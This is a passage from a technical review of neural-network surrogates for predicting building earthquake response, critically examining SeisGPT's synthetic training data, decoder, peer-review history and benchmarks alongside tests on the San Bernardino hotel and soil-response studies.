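Meng and colleagues generated detailed models of hundreds of thousands of buildings, because nobody has that many models of real ones. They fine-tuned an image generator on 232 colour-coded architectural drawings. One version draws a floor plan, a second places the columns and structural walls, and a third adds the beams. A program turns the finished drawing into a three-dimensional finite-element model and chooses the member sizes and reinforcement according to Chinese design codes. It then checks the storey drift and adjusts or discards any design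 that exceeds the limit. The limit in a rare, strong earthquake is 2% for frames and about 0.8% for buildings with only shear walls (solid concrete walls that resist sideways force).

| Type | Models | Storeys | Simulations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concrete frames | 150,000 | 1–10 | 1,300,000 |
| Frames with shear walls | 60,000 | 11–20 | 520,000 |
| Shear-wall buildings | 60,000 | 10–30 | 220,000 |
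| Real buildings | 694 | 2–30 | 13,880 |

The "real buildings" are also finite-element models, based on existing structures. Errors on them measure how far predictions are from a simulation program's output, not from the movement of a real building.

When a reviewer asked whether the invented buildings were realistic, the researchers compared them with the real ones on properties such as natural period, plan shape and the share of floor area taken up by walls. The two groups largely overlapped, but the comparison covers only buildings of 10 to 30 storeys, while more than half of the invented designs are frames of 1 to 10 storeys.

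The training data also leave out some of the most dangerous buildings. Every invented design meets a modern code, so old, poorly detailed concrete frames can enter only through the 694 real buildings. The simulations include irreversible damage such as crushed and cracked concrete and yielding steel, but the damage listed for columns does not include shear failure. The listed components also do not include infill masonry, which creates many short columns. SeisGPT therefore probably cannot predict the sudden shear failure of a short column, however closely it matches the simulations.

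### From stiffness to a response

To use SeisGPT on a new building, an engineer still needs a finite-element model of it. A program applies a unit force to one floor at a time and records how far every floor moves. It then finds the symmetric stiffness matrix K that best satisfies

K·U = F,

where each column of F is one of the forces and the same column of U holds the resulting displacements. A 20-storey building needs 20 of these static calculations in each horizontal direction, far less work than a nonlinear time-history analysis. The floor masses come directly from the model.

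The program uses the masses, K and an assumed damping to calculate a rough elastic response to the earthquake. Like the method of Kim and colleagues, SeisGPT then uses a network to correct a simplified mechanical result, but its network also takes the ground motion as input. A graph network encodes how mass and stiffness vary between floors, and a decoder combines all this information to produce the final response.

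The decoder imitates the way an elastic building vibrates. Dividing the stiffness by the masses gives the matrix

D = M^(−1/2)·K·M^(−1/2),

whose eigenvectors correspond to the building's vibration patterns and whose eigenvalues are the squares of their frequencies. Each pattern swings back and forth while it dies away. If p and q are its displacement and suitably scaled velocity, then over a short time without shaking they change approximately as

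(p, q) → e^(−α)·(p·cos θ − q·sin θ, p·sin θ + q·cos θ).

The angle θ is how far the swing advances, and α is how much it fades. For a pattern with a period of 1 second and 5% damping, a step of 0.02 seconds advances the swing by 7.2 degrees and shrinks it by about 0.6%. SeisGPT applies the same kind of shrinking rotation to pairs of numbers inside the network. Small subnetworks set α and θ for each building, and a further correction accounts for behaviour that departs from elastic vibration.

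The decoder is harder to interpret than this makes it look. Because buildings differ in height, the network first maps the floors onto 256 internal slots with a learned matrix L, and D becomes L·D·Lᵀ. This generally changes the eigenvalues, so Meng and colleagues warn that the new eigenvalues are not physical frequencies. An engineer therefore cannot check the building's natural period from the decoder. The mechanics built into the decoder also only encourage the predicted response to satisfy the equation of motion, without enforcing it.

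### Twenty seconds of memory

In *Physics-Informed Deep Learning-Based Real-Time Structural Response Prediction Method*, Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2024) trained SeisGPT's predecessor, Phy-Seisformer, autoregressively. An autoregressive network uses its own earlier predictions as input for later ones, so an early error can spread through the rest of the record. The Chinese version, *基于物理信息引导深度学习的建筑响应实时预测方法*, reports that Phy-Seisformer was at least 5,000 times faster than finite-element analysis.

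SeisGPT avoids this build-up of errors by predicting each short stretch separately. It takes in a window of 1,020 time steps (20.4 seconds) of ground motion and rough elastic response, and predicts the true response for only the last 20 steps (0.4 seconds). The window then moves forward. No prediction depends on an earlier one, so a computer can process many windows at once.

But a yielding building's response depends on shaking from further back than this. Suppose a strong pulse 10 seconds into an earthquake leaves a building leaning by 5 centimetres. When SeisGPT predicts the displacement at 40 seconds, its window starts at about 20 seconds, so it doesn't include the pulse. The rough response doesn't include the lean either, because an elastic building returns to its original position. The network therefore has almost no information that the building is leaning.

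Meng and colleagues found that shortening the window made surprisingly little difference. The average displacement error was 6.39% with either 1,000 or 500 steps of history, and 7.23% with 50 steps, which is one second. A heavily damaged building should need far more history than that, so most of the test responses were probably close to elastic, which would make the rough response already nearly correct. The supplement does not give the error of the rough response alone, which would settle this. A test on permanent displacement in long records would be even more informative.

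### Graphs of floors and graphs of beams

Each point in SeisGPT's graph network is a floor. *Efficient Full-Range Nonlinear Analyses of Structural Systems Based on Heterogeneous Graph Learning* (Song, Wang and Fan, 2025) presents StructGNN-N, a model whose much finer graph has a point for every joint, beam, column, brace, wall and slab. The graph is called heterogeneous because each kind of component is a separate type of point with its own list of properties. A small structure with four columns, eight beams, two braces, two walls, two slabs and twelve joints becomes a graph of 30 points.

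After the graph network encodes the structure, a second network combines this encoding with the load history and predicts the response throughout the structure. Song and colleagues report that the method is about 1,000 times faster than finite-element analysis and works on concrete structures with different layouts. The speed-up is smaller than SeisGPT's, but an engineer could use the predictions to look for problems around a particular column, which isn't possible with predictions for whole floors. Song and colleagues contrast their method with Phy-Seisformer, which they say addresses a specific structural system without information about the structure.

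Each layer updates a point only from its direct neighbours, so information travels one link per layer. In a graph like StructGNN-N's, information takes 60 layers to travel from the foundation to the roof of a 30-storey building, because each storey requires one step from joint to column and another from column to joint. But adding layers causes over-smoothing, in which the points' representations become more and more alike.

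Take three floors with the values 0, 0 and 6, and let each layer replace a floor's value with the average of itself and its direct neighbours. After one layer the values are 0, 2 and 3, and after two they are 1, 1.7 and 2.5. The gap between the top and bottom floors halves every time:

gap after n layers = 6 / 2ⁿ

After ten layers it is about 0.006. If the 6 marked an unusually flexible storey, the network would retain almost no information about where that storey was. Trained networks use adjustable weights instead of plain averages, but repeated mixing can have the same effect. Song and colleagues note that deeper heterogeneous graph networks perform worse, and that some researchers add shortcuts between distant points so that the network needs fewer layers.

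SeisGPT can span a tall building with only four graph layers because the stiffness matrix fitted to the finite-element model is dense, which links nearly every floor directly to every other. Plain averaging over such a graph would give all floors the same values after a single layer. SeisGPT can preserve the differences by learning how much weight each floor gives to the others, and by adding each layer's input to its output so that floors keep some of their original values.

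### What pretraining contributes

The strongest evidence that the 270,000 invented designs help is a comparison on 65 real buildings that Meng and colleagues kept out of training. A network trained only on the other 629 real buildings had an average displacement error of 11.89% of the peak. Training only on the invented designs reduced the error to 6.66%, and fine-tuning that network on the 629 real buildings lowered it only slightly further, to 6.39%.

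The first version reviewers saw seemed to show the opposite. It listed the lowest error, 6.33%, for the network without pretraining, and 6.56% for the pretrained and fine-tuned network. One reviewer concluded that two million simulations had brought no benefit or even slight harm. The researchers replied in the peer-review file that they had mislabelled the three networks. The earlier preprint supports this explanation, because a separate table there lists the fine-tuned network with exactly the scores that the mislabelled comparison gave for the network without pretraining.

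Meng and colleagues also trained SeisGPT on smaller shares of the invented data. The error was 4.61% with all of it, 15.69% with half and 53.69% with a twentieth. They take this as evidence that more data help, but a shortage of data can hardly explain the 53.69% error. A twentieth is still about 13,500 buildings, yet the error is more than four times that of the network trained on 629 real ones. The test sets may differ, but the smaller runs probably had too few training steps. For the 629 buildings, the researchers had added extra passes through the data to avoid this. Repeating the experiment with the same number of steps for every share would separate the effect of less data from that of less training.

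An engineer can also adapt SeisGPT to a single building with low-rank adaptation, which freezes each large weight matrix and trains a small correction to it. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, this adjusts 2.1 million numbers instead of 16.8 million. In the preprint, which used an older decoder, training on nine response histories from a building roughly halved the error on a tenth history. The histories were simulated, and few real buildings have records from nine strong earthquakes.

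The table compares SeisGPT with Phy-Seisformer and with the best of seven other networks. SeisGPT's pretraining data included no steel, masonry or base-isolated buildings. Base-isolated buildings sit on flexible bearings that reduce the shaking above them. The first four rows are for displacement, but the supplement does not specify the quantity for the last three.

| Test buildings | SeisGPT error | Phy-Seisformer error | Best other network | SeisGPT correlation |
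| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concrete frames | 3.8% | 12.3% | 6.9% | 0.962 |
| Frames with shear walls | 4.0% | 12.7% | 7.3% | 0.968 |
| Shear-wall buildings | 6.1% | 10.5% | 9.1% | 0.948 |
| Real buildings, after fine-tuning | 6.4% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 0.942 |
| Steel frames | 3.4% | 17.2% | 10.5% | 0.968 |
| Masonry | 10.0% | 17.3% | 14.9% | 0.865 |
| Base-isolated | 8.3% | 19.9% | 15.7% | 0.873 |

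SeisGPT is clearly ahead in every row, but these are average normalised errors, which quiet stretches of a record can make look small. The correlations give a better idea of the remaining error. For a response that swings around zero, a prediction with correlation r has a relative L2 error of at least

√(1 − r²).

At the average correlation for real buildings, the error is 33%, and for masonry it is 50%. Errors this large can come from slightly wrong timing as well as wrong peaks, so the peaks are not necessarily off by as much.

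### A new decoder and a lasting disagreement

The reviewer who questioned pretraining also objected that SeisGPT combined well-known components, including a standard Transformer decoder. In response, Meng and colleagues replaced that decoder with the vibration-based one and trained both versions under the same conditions. On the real buildings, the new decoder reduced the displacement error from 7.45% to 6.39%. (The reply to the reviewers gives the Transformer's error as 8.11%, but the published supplement gives 7.45%.) The whole network shrank from 1,764 million to 570 million parameters and ran 2.3 times as fast.

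The savings in size and speed are convincing, but the gain in accuracy is less certain. The submission's first version, which had a Transformer decoder, reported an error of 6.33% on 65 real buildings, slightly lower than the new decoder's. If the test buildings were the same, the Transformer in the later comparison may not have been trained as well as the one in the first version. For acceleration, the published model did improve on the first version, reducing the error from 2.43% to 1.95%.

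Two reviewers supported publication after the revision. The third said the content might be technically correct but still opposed publication for lack of novelty and recommended a more specialised journal.

### Close to collapse

The training data exclude simulations that became numerically unstable, which often happens as a building approaches collapse. A reviewer called this a serious limitation for a model proposed for assessing earthquake damage. Meng and colleagues responded by running incremental dynamic analysis on the 65 real buildings, scaling up 22 earthquake records until the finite-element program could no longer find a stable solution. This gave 1,430 combinations of building and record.

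For each combination, they noted the intensity at which the drift first exceeded each of the Hazus thresholds for slight, moderate, extensive and complete damage, once using the simulated drifts and once using SeisGPT's. The figures below come from the peer-review file.

| Damage state | Median error in intensity | Correlation with simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slight | 8.9% | 0.967 |
| Moderate | 12.0% | 0.965 |
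| Extensive | 13.0% | 0.958 |
| Complete | 11.9% | 0.960 |

These are good results for a network trained mostly on well-behaved buildings. But the comparison counts a case only if both methods reach the threshold. It therefore leaves out the most dangerous kind of mistake, where the simulation predicts complete damage just before becoming unstable but SeisGPT underestimates the drift and never reaches the threshold. The researchers already have the drifts, so they could easily count these cases separately. The median errors also do not show whether the estimates are too high or too low, and a consistent overestimate of about 12% can lower a calculated damage probability by more than a third, as in the earlier fragility example.

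SeisGPT does not predict collapse. A criterion in the finite-element program determines where each series of tests ends, and the researchers say that the network does not replace it. An engineer who used SeisGPT alone could keep scaling up the shaking and still get finite displacements, with no sign that the building should have collapsed.

### Twisting, bell towers and brick walls

One reviewer asked how the simplified model handles twisting. It has one sideways displacement per floor and no rotation, but part of the effect of twisting is still present in its stiffness. Suppose a single floor has a sideways stiffness k of 100 meganewtons per metre, acting 2 metres from the centre of mass, and a rotational stiffness k_θ of 3,600 meganewton-metres per radian. Pushing the floor at its centre also makes it rotate, so the measured stiffness is

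k_eff = k − (k·e)²/k_θ = 100 − 200²/3,600 ≈ 89,

where e is the 2-metre offset. The simplified model is therefore correctly more flexible than one that ignores twisting.

The final network still does not predict each floor's rotation. Meng and colleagues point out that it is trained on full three-dimensional simulations, so it can correct the movement of the floor as a whole. But it outputs only one displacement per floor in each direction, so even a perfect prediction would be too low for the columns that twisting moves furthest, as in the earlier example of the flat frame. The simulations also shake the building in one direction at a time, whereas a real earthquake shakes it in both at once. For a building that yields, adding the two separate responses does not give the correct combined response.

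A second reviewer asked about churches and bell towers. The researchers replied that they could not apply SeisGPT to structures without defined floors, because its inputs, outputs and error scores are organised by floor.

The reviewer also asked how the masonry simulations represent brittle damage. They divide each wall into large blocks joined by links that can crack and crush. The stress in a link is

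σ = (1 − d)·E₀·(ε − ε_p),

where E₀ is the original stiffness, ε the stretch and ε_p its permanent part. The damage d rises from 0 to 1 as the link loses its stiffness. At d = 0.5, the same elastic stretch produces half the original stress. Simulations of this kind leave out individual bricks and mortar joints. The test covers 33 masonry buildings, and SeisGPT's correlation there was clearly lower than for concrete. For base isolation there were only four buildings. The steel frames, by contrast, had slightly lower errors than the concrete frames on which SeisGPT trained, which suggests that steel was not a very demanding test.

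SeisGPT is less accurate when records have a higher sampling rate than its training data. It was trained on records with 50 samples per second, where its average error was 4.6%. The error rose to 6.9% at 100 samples per second, a common rate for real sensors, and to 10.8% at 1,000. The researchers originally called the model robust to changes in sampling rate, but after a reviewer objected, they presented the test as a way of finding the model's limits. An engineer should convert records to 50 samples per second before using the model.

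### How much faster it really is

A reviewer objected to the original claim of a roughly 40,000-fold speed-up because the network and the simulations had run on different kinds of processor. Meng and colleagues then added simulations that ran partly on a graphics processor, and replaced "real-time" in the title with "rapid".

The revised SeisGPT needs 0.39 seconds for 1,000 time steps, or 20 seconds of shaking. The simulations took 39 minutes to 6.6 hours on a conventional processor, and 36 minutes to 4.1 hours with the graphics processor. SeisGPT is roughly 5,500 to 37,000 times faster than the simulations that used the graphics processor. The graphics processor speeds up the simulations only modestly because it helps solve the equations, while the conventional processor still updates the materials and checks the balance of forces.

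These times exclude building the finite-element model and extracting its stiffness matrix, which SeisGPT also requires. If each of the two million training simulations had taken as long as the quickest of those above, a single processor would have needed about 150 years to run them.

### One sensor on a shake table

Meng and colleagues tested a variant of SeisGPT, called SeisGPT-R, on physical measurements. SeisGPT-R takes readings from a few sensors as an additional input and reconstructs the movement of the other floors. The researchers built a 1/10-scale concrete model of a 131-metre building (43 storeys, according to the preprint) planned above a railway depot in Guangzhou. They put the model on a shake table, a platform that reproduces earthquake motion, and ran ten tests, from frequent mild shaking to rare strong shaking. They gave SeisGPT-R the motion of the table and the readings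 of a single sensor, then compared its reconstruction with the other sensors' readings.

SeisGPT-R came closer to the measurements than a carefully tuned finite-element model on all three scores. Each finite-element simulation took one to two days, while the network ran in real time. But the network had a measurement from the structure itself, while the simulation had only the motion of the shake table. A fairer baseline would use the same sensor, for example by updating the finite-element model to match its reading. An even simpler baseline would assume that the building sways in its slowest vibration pattern and scale that pattern to the reading. This might work well for a tall building, and comparing the network with it would show how much the large network adds.

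The supplement places the sensor at mid-height, but the preprint places it on the 11th floor, which would be much lower in a 43-storey building. The researchers also moved the sensor between mid-height and the roof and got the best results near mid-height. They suggest that a sensor there captures more of the building's overall motion. Part of the reason may be that no floor is very far from the middle. The experiment didn't test positions below mid-height, which might have worked even better, although the middle also did better in simulations of the 65 real buildings.

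## What happens on real structures

Tests of these networks often use records from a six-storey concrete hotel in San Bernardino, California, designed in 1970. Nine accelerometers at ground level, on the third floor and on the roof have recorded earthquakes there since 1987. Zhang and colleagues tested PhyCNN on 23 of the records, and Biswas and Yadav later tested PhyULSTM on the same data. Both teams trained their networks on 11 earthquakes and used another 4 to monitor the training.

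Neither test provides much evidence about physics-informed learning, because neither network had the equation of motion in its training objective. Each was trained to predict displacements whose second derivatives match the measured accelerations. Biswas and Yadav say they dropped the physics loss because they did not know the hotel's mass, stiffness and damping. But the physics loss in their simulated tests contains none of these, so they could have kept it, though it would have made little difference with a freely chosen force.

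### How strongly the hotel shook

| Records | Number | Peak ground acceleration | Peak floor displacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 11 | 0.003–0.094 g | 0.15–8.5 mm |
| Validation | 4 | 0.005–0.019 g | 0.17–1.5 mm |
| Test, weak response | 6 | 0.005–0.012 g | 0.26–1.1 mm |
| Test, Northridge 1994 | 1 | 0.07 g | 27 mm |
| Test, Landers 1992 | 1 | 0.08 g | 94 mm |

In 18 of the 23 earthquakes, the hotel moved less than 2 millimetres. The six weak test records are also easy to predict because of how Zhang and colleagues chose the training records. They plotted displacement against ground acceleration and trained on the records around the outer edge of the plotted points, plus a few typical ones, so the weak test records lie inside the training range.

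Northridge and Landers lie well outside the range of the training data. The strongest ground acceleration in the training set, 0.094 g, came from a small earthquake 5 kilometres away and moved the hotel 8.5 millimetres. Landers, a much larger earthquake 80 kilometres away, had a lower peak acceleration but moved the hotel 11 times as far. Large, distant earthquakes produce more of the slow shaking that mid-rise buildings respond to.

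Neither paper describes damage to the hotel. If its storeys are about 3 metres high, the Landers displacement corresponds to an average drift of roughly 0.5%, which could have cracked partitions and perhaps some concrete. The six weak records correspond to drifts of less than 0.01%, too little to cause damage.

Zhang and colleagues judge from plotted histories that PhyCNN predicted both strong responses well. This is encouraging, but it also suggests that the building stayed close to elastic, because the network was trained only on movements of a few millimetres and had no examples of yielding to learn from.

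They nevertheless used the network to draw a fragility curve by feeding it 100 scaled ground motions and counting how often the drift exceeded 0.5%. The resulting probabilities were 47% at 0.1 g, 78% at 0.2 g and 90% at 0.3 g. An average drift of 0.5% is about 90 millimetres at the roof, more than ten times the largest displacement in the training data, and only the Landers record reaches that displacement. At 0.3 g, more than three times the strongest recorded shaking, there is no recorded response to compare the curve with.

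### Nearly every time step right, but not the peak

PhyULSTM's prediction errors were within ±5% of each record's peak displacement at 99.89% of time steps on the third floor and 98.05% on the roof, compared with 97% and 93% for PhyCNN. Mean peak errors were larger, at 11.88% for PhyULSTM and 27.65% for PhyCNN.

These figures are compatible because strong movement takes up little of each record. A record has 7,200 time steps, so 1.95% of it is about 140 steps, enough to include the peaks of the largest swings. Most of the score comes from the quiet stretches, as it does for the model that always predicts zero. On the third floor, only about eight steps per record fall outside the band, which makes a 12% error at the peak unlikely there, so the larger peak errors were probably on the roof.

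Biswas and Yadav also report relative L2 errors of 0.23% for PhyULSTM and 0.28% for PhyCNN, but these are probably fractions, meaning 23% and 28%. PhyULSTM's root-mean-square error was 0.00113, presumably in centimetres. If that were 0.23% of the response, the typical displacement would be about 0.5 centimetres, several times the highest peak in any of the weak test records. If it were 23%, the typical displacement would be 0.005 centimetres, which fits those records well.

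The scores seem to leave out the two strong earthquakes, because the mean and median root-mean-square errors are nearly equal, at 0.00113 and 0.00102. Landers moved the hotel almost 90 times as far as the strongest of the weak test records, so including it would almost certainly have raised the mean far above the median. If the scores cover only the weak records, a 12% peak error is between 0.03 and 0.13 millimetres. That is impressive as signal processing, but it is not evidence that the network can predict damage.

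### Simulated soil and recorded soil

Wu and colleagues compare simulated and recorded performance more directly, because they trained the same kind of neural network on both types of data for a single site. They took 1,000 records from IBRH13, a station in Japan's KiK-net system with one sensor in deep rock and another at the surface, and trained a neural network to predict the surface motion from the rock motion. For the simulated version, they passed the same rock motions through a computer model of seven soil layers.

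| Score on test records | Simulated surface motion | Recorded surface motion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time steps within the error band | 97.98% (±2%) | 88.84% (band not stated) |
| Mean peak error | 1.60% | 25.02% |
| Correlation | 0.998 | 0.662 |

The first row is hard to interpret because the 88.84% appears in a column headed "CI95%" and the paper does not restate the error band for the recorded data. If the band is wider than ±2%, the true drop in accuracy is larger than the two percentages suggest. The other rows can be compared directly and show a severe drop, with a mean peak error about 16 times as large on real records.

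The band score also differs little between good networks and worse ones. A version without the physics loss or extra training data scored 88.09%, less than a percentage point below the best version, but its peak error was 32.54%. Adding only the physics loss lowered the peak error to 30.51%, and adding only augmented data (copies of the training records with small changes in noise, size and timing) lowered it to 28.59%. Adding both lowered it to 25.02%.

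The physics loss alone may have contributed very little here. When Wu and colleagues varied how many time steps the network groups together, from one to ten, the peak error ranged from 28 to 33%. A two-point improvement is smaller than that spread, so they would need to repeat the training several times to show that it is real. The benefit was clearer on simulated data, where the physics loss cut the worst peak error among 100 test records from 30% to about 9%.

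They put more weight on the response spectrum, which gives the peak response of single masses with a range of natural periods. Engineers use such spectra in design. The predicted and recorded spectra had an average correlation of 0.951, and the researchers argue that the lower correlation between the time histories partly reflects harmless errors in timing. A slip of one sample, 0.01 seconds, can indeed reduce the correlation, but by an amount that depends on the frequency f:

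r = cos(2π·f·0.01)

With a one-sample slip, the correlation is still 0.95 at 5 Hz. It falls to 0.66 only at about 13 Hz, faster than most buildings sway, so a slip is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The correlation between spectra also does not depend on their size, so it can be high even if the predicted spectrum is much too low.

All the records have peak surface accelerations below about 0.1 g. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test stronger shaking, in which soil softens considerably.

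The accuracy of predicted fragility curves for piles, the long columns that carry a structure's weight down into the ground, can vary between regions. In *A physics-informed transformer framework for seismic response modeling and fragility evaluation*, Wan and Jia (2026) used a network to predict how piles and the surrounding soil respond to earthquakes, then corrected the fragility curves for the network's uncertainty. The results differed from those of finite-element simulations by about 2.3% for the New Madrid region in the central United States and by 4 to 15% for Coos Bay in Oregon. These figures don't include any error in the simulations' soil model.

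### Finding damage in a structure

Engineers also use physics-informed networks to look for damage in existing structures. *Physics-informed intelligence in structural health monitoring* (2026) covers 42 primary studies and eight reviews on bridges, published from 2021 to 2026. It grades the evidence on seven criteria and concludes that a model's readiness for use depends partly on how researchers validated it and whether they calibrated it in the field. Its summary does not give the number of primary studies that used field data.

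A common way to find damage is to train an autoencoder on recordings from the healthy structure and flag new recordings that it reconstructs poorly. Acharya, Wang and Jahanshahi, in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning-Driven Structural Digital Twin for Damage Identification*, point out that autoencoders mostly learn to copy their input, so they can miss subtle damage. Their method uses a physics-informed network to narrow the gap between a finite-element model's predictions and the real structure's response.

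Errors in the finite-element model matter because the effects of damage are often small. Natural frequency varies with the square root of stiffness, so a 4% loss of stiffness lowers the frequency by only about 2%. If the model's predicted frequency is off by 5%, that drop is hard to detect. A network flexible enough to correct the model's error could also hide the damage by correcting for its effects. Researchers can guard against this by training the correction only on data from the healthy structure and then keeping it fixed.

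Laboratory frames make the task easier. A well-known benchmark is a four-storey steel frame, 3.6 metres tall, at the University of British Columbia. Researchers fitted it with 15 accelerometers and created damage by removing braces and loosening bolts. They knew exactly what had changed and when, and removing a brace alters the stiffness much more abruptly than corrosion does.

On a large structure, the effects of weather can be mistaken for damage. Engineers monitored the Z24 bridge in Switzerland for most of a year and then damaged it in stages before its demolition in 1998. In freezing weather the asphalt stiffened and the bridge's natural frequencies rose. The damage tests took place in summer, so a network could separate many healthy recordings from damaged ones by the effects of temperature alone. A fair test therefore has to compare recordings made in similar weather.

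For earthquake damage, a seven-storey concrete hotel in Van Nuys, Los Angeles, would be a better test than the San Bernardino hotel. In *Seismic Response of an Instrumented Reinforced Concrete Building Founded on Piles*, Ivanovic analysed its response to nine earthquakes and three aftershocks between 1971 and 1994. Two of the earthquakes damaged it. In the second, Northridge, the peak acceleration at the base was about 0.47 g, five times the strongest shaking in the San Bernardino records. Goel, Lynn and colleagues report that columns on the south side of the fourth floor failed in shear.

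An engineer can measure some of this damage without a network. If the floor masses are known, the recorded accelerations give the force on the building, and plotting that force against displacement shows how much stiffness the building has lost. Dowgala and Irfanoglu (2017), in *Extracting Empirical Capacity Curves*, applied this method to the Van Nuys hotel. It works only after the earthquake, whereas a surrogate is supposed to predict the damage beforehand. But it is an obvious baseline for any network meant to detect damage from the same recordings.

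### What a few sensors miss

Recordings of motion cannot reveal how heavy a building is. In the equation for a single elastic mass,

m·(a + a_g) = −c·v − k·x,

doubling m, c and k leaves the motion unchanged. A network or a finite-element analyst can therefore recover only ratios such as k/m, and has to get the mass from drawings or surveys.

The problem is worse when the ground motion is also unknown, because different combinations of structure and shaking can produce nearly the same recordings. Impraimakis (2025), in *Deep recurrent-convolutional neural network learning and physics Kalman filtering comparison*, tried to infer the load on a building from its movement. One method was a Kalman filter, which predicts the motion with a mechanical model and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. Impraimakis did not apply the filter to the San Bernardino hotel because it could not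 recover the shaking efficiently without assuming some of the building's properties.

The hotel has no sensors between the third floor and the roof, four storeys apart. Suppose the roof moves 4 centimetres relative to the third floor. With 3-metre storeys, the average drift is 0.33%. If one weak storey accounts for 2.5 centimetres of the movement, its drift is 0.83%, but the recordings look much the same as if the movement were spread evenly. A network trained on these recordings has no examples of how the movement divides between the storeys. A finite-element model can estimate the split from the sizes of the columns, though the estimate may be wrong.

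Measuring twisting requires still more sensors. To capture a floor's rotation and its movement in both horizontal directions, engineers need at least three sensors on that floor, including two that point the same way and are set apart. Nine sensors on three levels would be just enough if they were positioned correctly. But the published tests plot only one displacement history for the third floor and one for the roof, so they do not show whether a network can predict twisting. This is a disadvantage for irregular buildings compared with finite-element analysis, which can include the full floor plan.

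### Soil, age and repair

Engineers often simulate buildings with a fixed base, although soil gives way a little. If the foundation of a 20-metre building tilts by 0.001 radians, the roof moves 2 centimetres without bending the columns. A network trained on roof displacement learns this movement together with the bending, and an engineer who converts the total to drift will overestimate the strain on the frame.

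The soil also lengthens the natural period. For a building treated as a single mass at height H, the usual approximation is

T_soil = T·√(1 + k/k_x + k·H²/k_θ),

where T is the period on a fixed base, k is the stiffness of the building, and k_x and k_θ are the soil's resistance to sliding and tilting. If the last two terms are 0.05 and 0.20, the period is 12% longer than on a fixed base. If strong shaking halves the stiffness of the soil, both terms double and the period becomes 22% longer. Recordings of mild earthquakes contain the 12% but not the 22%. The Van Nuys hotel stands on piles in loose soil, where such changes are likely to matter. A finite-element model with a fixed base misses the effect completely, and one with soil springs depends on the stiffness the engineer gives them.

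Buildings also change over the years. A 20% loss of stiffness, from cracking for example, lengthens the natural period by about 12%. By the time a network trained on the original building has predicted five full swings, the real building has completed only about four and a half, so the predicted and actual motions are in opposite directions.

The San Bernardino tests do not measure how quickly a trained network becomes outdated, because the training, validation and weak test records all come from 2009 to 2018 and the two strong test records are older. Training on early records and testing on later ones would show the effect of ageing. After a repair or retrofit, an engineer can immediately add any new braces to a finite-element model. A network trained on recordings needs data from new earthquakes, unless its inputs describe the structure, as SeisGPT's do.

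### Brittle failure and collapse

Damage like the shear failures at Van Nuys may not be predictable from earlier records, because a column can behave elastically in several earthquakes and then fail suddenly. A finite-element model can predict such a failure only if the engineer has included a rule for it, and many models don't have one.

Masonry has similar problems because its mortar joints crack early and its walls can fail suddenly. SeisGPT was noticeably less accurate for masonry than for concrete, even when tested against simulations.

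There are almost no recordings of real buildings near collapse to learn from. Simulations can fill the gap, but they often become unstable at that stage, and SeisGPT's training data exclude the ones that did. When a calculation fails, finite-element analysts also have difficulty telling whether the building collapsed or the program ran into numerical trouble. Shake-table tests to collapse provide independent evidence, but a scaled laboratory model usually lacks the soil, partitions and past repairs of a real building.

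### The cost of adding the equations

The computation a physics loss requires depends on the equations in it. Wu and colleagues require only that displacement, velocity and acceleration agree with one another, which made each training pass about 15% slower (11.2 seconds instead of 9.7). But in the bridge-loading study, checking the balance of forces made training nearly 14 times as long for a structure with 56 nodes, and the researchers judged it infeasible for a real railway bridge with 1,882 nodes.

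Finite-element programs solve the same large systems of equations, but for one earthquake at a time, while a training run may check them thousands of times for every record in the training set. The extra computation is worthwhile only if the penalty clearly improves the predictions, and so far there is little evidence that it does for recorded data.

### Few records and few simple rivals

The San Bernardino records have in effect become a shared benchmark. PhyCNN and PhyULSTM were both tested on them, and Impraimakis used 21, again with 11 for training, 4 for validation and 6 for testing. Sharing data makes results easier to compare, but if researchers keep choosing designs that score well on the same six earthquakes, scores will improve even if the networks get no better at predicting structural response to new ones.

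Six earthquakes are also too few to rank networks of similar quality. If two networks were equally good, one would still beat the other in at least five of six tests about 22% of the time by chance. Biswas and Yadav report average errors for the hotel but not the errors for each earthquake, so readers cannot check how consistent PhyULSTM's advantage is.

More records from damaged buildings exist. Naeim's *Learning from Structural and Nonstructural Seismic Performance of 20 Extensively Instrumented Buildings* describes a two-year project after the Northridge earthquake that combined sensor recordings with damage inspections. A benchmark built from such cases would test these models under the stronger shaking for which engineers want them. It would need careful preparation, because the buildings differ in layout, sensors and soil.

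The comparisons are often too easy, because most studies compare a new network with older networks and few include a simple mechanical model calibrated to the same data. For San Bernardino, an engineer could model the hotel with two elastic vibration patterns and fit the period, damping and size of each to the 11 training records. This model might well match PhyULSTM in the weak test earthquakes, where the hotel moved by about a millimetre or less. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Biswas and Yadav report such a test.

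Impraimakis comes closest, though for the reverse problem of estimating the load. In a simulated six-storey frame with a shaking machine on the top floor, the Kalman filter was compared with three networks trained on only 11 examples. For each of the six test loads, the best network's accumulated error was 3 to 23 times the filter's. The filter had an advantage because its mechanical model used the same kind of equations as the simulated frame. Even so, the result shows how well a simple physical method can work when its assumptions hold.

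On the real hotel, the convolutional network gave the best results, though it had been the worst on the simulated frame, and the filter was not a usable alternative. The results may have differed partly because an earthquake shakes the whole building through its base, while the machine pushed on only one floor. A ranking from one simulated test is therefore a poor basis for choosing a network for a real building.

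In 2024, Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim reviewed 76 papers that claimed machine learning had outperformed a standard numerical method on fluid-related equations. Of these, 60 (79%) had used a weak baseline, such as a slow numerical method or one run at much higher accuracy than the network's. That percentage does not apply to earthquake engineering, where nobody appears to have made a similar count. But the same mistake is easy to make here, for example by timing a network against a very detailed finite-element model when a coarser one would be just as accurate as the network.

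The Van Nuys hotel would allow a much more demanding comparison. Researchers could build a network, a calibrated elastic model and a finite-element model from the drawings and the recordings made before 1994, then use each to predict the response to the Northridge earthquake from the motion at the base. They could check the predicted peak displacements against the recordings, and check against the inspection reports whether any method predicted the worst damage on the right floor.
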